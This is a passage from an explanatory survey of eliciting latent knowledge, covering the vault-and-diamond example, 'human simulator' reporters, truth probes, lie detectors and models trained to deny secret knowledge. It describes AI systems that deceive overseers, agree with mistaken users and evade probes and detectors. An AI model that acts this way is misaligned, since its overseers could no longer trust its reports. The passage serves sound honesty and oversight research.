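If training had made the machine answer honestly, an overseer could ask it whether a plan had worked and might not need to learn its concepts. But that training requires correct answers to such questions, which the overseer doesn't have.

### Why the missing answers cannot go into the training set

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can reward correct answers about temperature, which the reports contain, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The system may be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining, perhaps better than its developers can, but they can base the reward only on what they observe.

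The developers can mark some of the system's answers, but not those about sunshine. They could guess the correct answers or leave those questions out, but neither would ensure that the system reports what it has inferred. Even people who see all of a system's data may be unable to interpret it, for example when a drone's laser scanner sends its operator a cloud of points.

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. To make them, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts. Information is accessible if someone can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable information also provides it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also correctly predict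 them a month ahead. All other information is inaccessible. Whether a fact is accessible therefore depends partly on how models generalise.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) frames this as the research problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, whatever form that knowledge takes inside it. In the paper's main example, a vault protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the vault's many devices, so an AI system operates them.

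1. A predictor receives the camera's recording so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge some of the predicted videos, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search program looks for actions whose predicted video people would approve.

The owner only has to understand the video, not the actions. But some actions, such as putting a screen in front of the camera, lead to a good video and a missing diamond. Extra cameras would make this sensor tampering harder, but a clever enough plan could defeat all of them, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

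If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, something in its computation must represent the screen. The owner therefore adds a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter on cases they understand, for instance by letting a weak AI system run the vault so that any tampering is obvious.

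Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's computation and puts them into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

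| What happens | Used in training | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens, then takes it | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| A thief sends the camera a perfect false image, then takes it | No | Missing | Present |

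Both reporters get every training question right, so their scores can't show which one the owner has. If the people labelling the cases miss even one theft, the human simulator scores higher, because it makes the same mistake.

A reporter for the contract translation would say whether the English means the same as the Portuguese. The overseer could train it on short sentences they had checked with a phrase book. When asked about "in the event of resolution", a direct translator would say the meaning was wrong, while a human simulator would say it was right because the overseer would think so.

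### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

The builder might suggest having the person who tampers with the camera write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could discover. Someone exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. This reporter matches the direct translator in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

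People could try to learn that physics with the help of AI assistants, but producing explanations that people can follow may take far more computing power than training a predictor. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds into a particular shape could take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. With limited computing power, people's understanding would then fall behind the predictor's. Imitative generalisation might find the most useful background knowledge possible within that limit, but that knowledge might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was there.

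The builder could also choose between reporters by how they work. The predictor presumably works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. A direct translator needs only the diamond's location, whereas a human simulator needs the predicted video. Training could therefore penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation.

The breaker replies with a scenario in which a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that outputs "present" based on what people will believe therefore finishes earlier than an honest one, and the penalty favours it over the honest one.

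### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample is a situation in which the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, even though the system understands the question and has the information to answer correctly. The situation only has to be possible, so a counterexample shows that a training strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and that direct translation could plausibly be the most natural way to answer.

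They focus on the worst case because a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon after systems surpass humans, leaving too little time to develop another. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone can be certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They call a system robustly capable if it chooses the best action however its environment changes. For example, a capable weather system whose answers are checked against a second weather station would stop relying on its own wind gauge once it learned that the gauge had jammed. A system that predicts the evaluator's verdict can be just as capable as an honest one, so the feedback gives no basis for rejecting it.

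The theorem does not establish how likely this outcome is. It also does not rule out methods that take a system's internal workings into account. The weak-to-strong experiments are mixed evidence about ordinary training, because the students avoided some of their supervisors' mistakes but did worst at predicting people's preferences.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling a model how unreliable its feedback was. The model saw a user's answers to simple sums and had to say whether each was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label described how easily agreement could sway the evaluator. In the final test, the label described a kind of evaluator the model had never encountered in training, one who gave no credit for false agreement.

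The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% figure is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. The method also requires the overseer to describe how their feedback goes wrong. The owner of the vault could warn the model that cameras can be fooled, but couldn't say which of their own judgements were mistaken.

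### Reading the answer from inside a model

Instead of relying on what a model says, researchers have tried to read what it knows from its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. A linear probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

*P*(true) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*w* · *h*)],

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training chooses the weights that best separate true statements from false ones.

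Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Contrast Consistent Search, a 2022 method, looks for a probe without using correct answers, relying instead on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this and other probes on models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 37 + 15 = 62 counts as correct.

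The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers. Contrast Consistent Search recovered 54% when it learned from the easy questions, but only 15% when it used all the questions, as its designers intended.

Some probes also had a version of the reporter's problem. In the later layers, they predicted what the model was going to say instead of what was true. Probes in the middle layers gave better results.

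*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studied a problem closer to the example of the misleading camera. It trained models to predict several measurements of an outcome, then tested whether methods that had learned from reliable measurements could identify the real outcome when the measurements were misleading.

### Harder questions and unfamiliar lies

More recent work has examined where probes fail. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, with some exceptions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Probes were almost perfect on simple facts, such as which country Paris is in. But probes trained on these facts in the early layers misclassified almost all negative sentences, such as "The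 city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes trained in the middle layers classified them correctly.

Probes trained on easier questions did worse when the task was counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the first probe failed to detect. This is a serious problem for an overseer who can label only the easier questions. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the difference, and the study used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

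Probes can also fail on questions no harder than those they learned from. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 when a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did no better when the researchers asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements were expected.

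Agreeing with an expert who is wrong is close to what a human simulator does, so a probe that misses it would be of little use to the vault's owner. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, which suggests that the model represents something they have in common. But to train that probe, someone had to know which of the model's answers that agreed with the expert were false. Training the model to be a chat assistant seems to have made the problem worse. For the largest model, a probe trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these answers before that training and 0.62 after.

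The choice of training examples therefore matters, and it varies widely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, one trained on a single question answered "yes" and "no" and another on 129,776 responses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that probes trained by telling a model to be honest or deceptive detect its intent to deceive, not the content of what it says. Such a probe might miss a human simulator, which could give false answers simply because it had learned to predict what people believe.

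### Models trained to keep secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second AI system, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue, which often revealed the secret without looking inside the model.

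*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) questions whether models like these believe what they deny. It reports that the earlier model, when given unfamiliar questions, treated the user as male 23% of the time. A model that has only learned to produce certain replies isn't lying, so a lie detector that finds nothing may be working correctly.

They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering, and kept only the responses in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model reasoned that the user was female and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender but should deny knowing it, and then denied it.

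The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe used after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
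| A classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because experimenters need some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Their tests therefore can't include lies that no method would reveal.

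Their results on prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. But they found an error in an earlier study, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Some methods ask the model itself what it knows or whether its answers are true. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that are censored on certain subjects and found that asking the same model to classify its own answer worked well as a lie detector. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows. Both methods depend on the model's answers about itself, so they need separate evidence that those answers are honest.

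### Whether anyone has tested knowledge that people lack

In all these experiments, as in the weak-to-strong ones, the researchers needed to know the correct answers to measure success. Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers and withheld the hard ones from the probe. The studies of counting and of different kinds of truth also used known answers. The experimenters had given the secret-keeping models the information that the auditor lacked. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive, but recognising a wrong answer also requires knowing the right one.

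Withholding answers is a reasonable way to test whether a method carries over from easy questions to harder ones. But it can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what well-informed people believe, because well-informed people believe the truth about cities and sums. The second probe, which would work like the reporter that simulates a more thorough person, would pass these tests but fail on questions whose answers nobody knows.

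The chess experiment with AlphaZero involved ideas that were new to people, but it tested whether grandmasters could learn them, not whether a system would report them honestly.

Researchers could get closer by asking about things that nobody knows yet but that people will be able to observe later. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from the predicted position. Researchers could similarly record a model's answers about an experiment before running it, then check them against the results. A correct answer would be evidence that the method had extracted knowledge people lacked. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, since the model might have been honest but mistaken. This test would still not cover a theft that nobody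 ever discovers, because the owner would never observe that the diamond in the vault was a fake.
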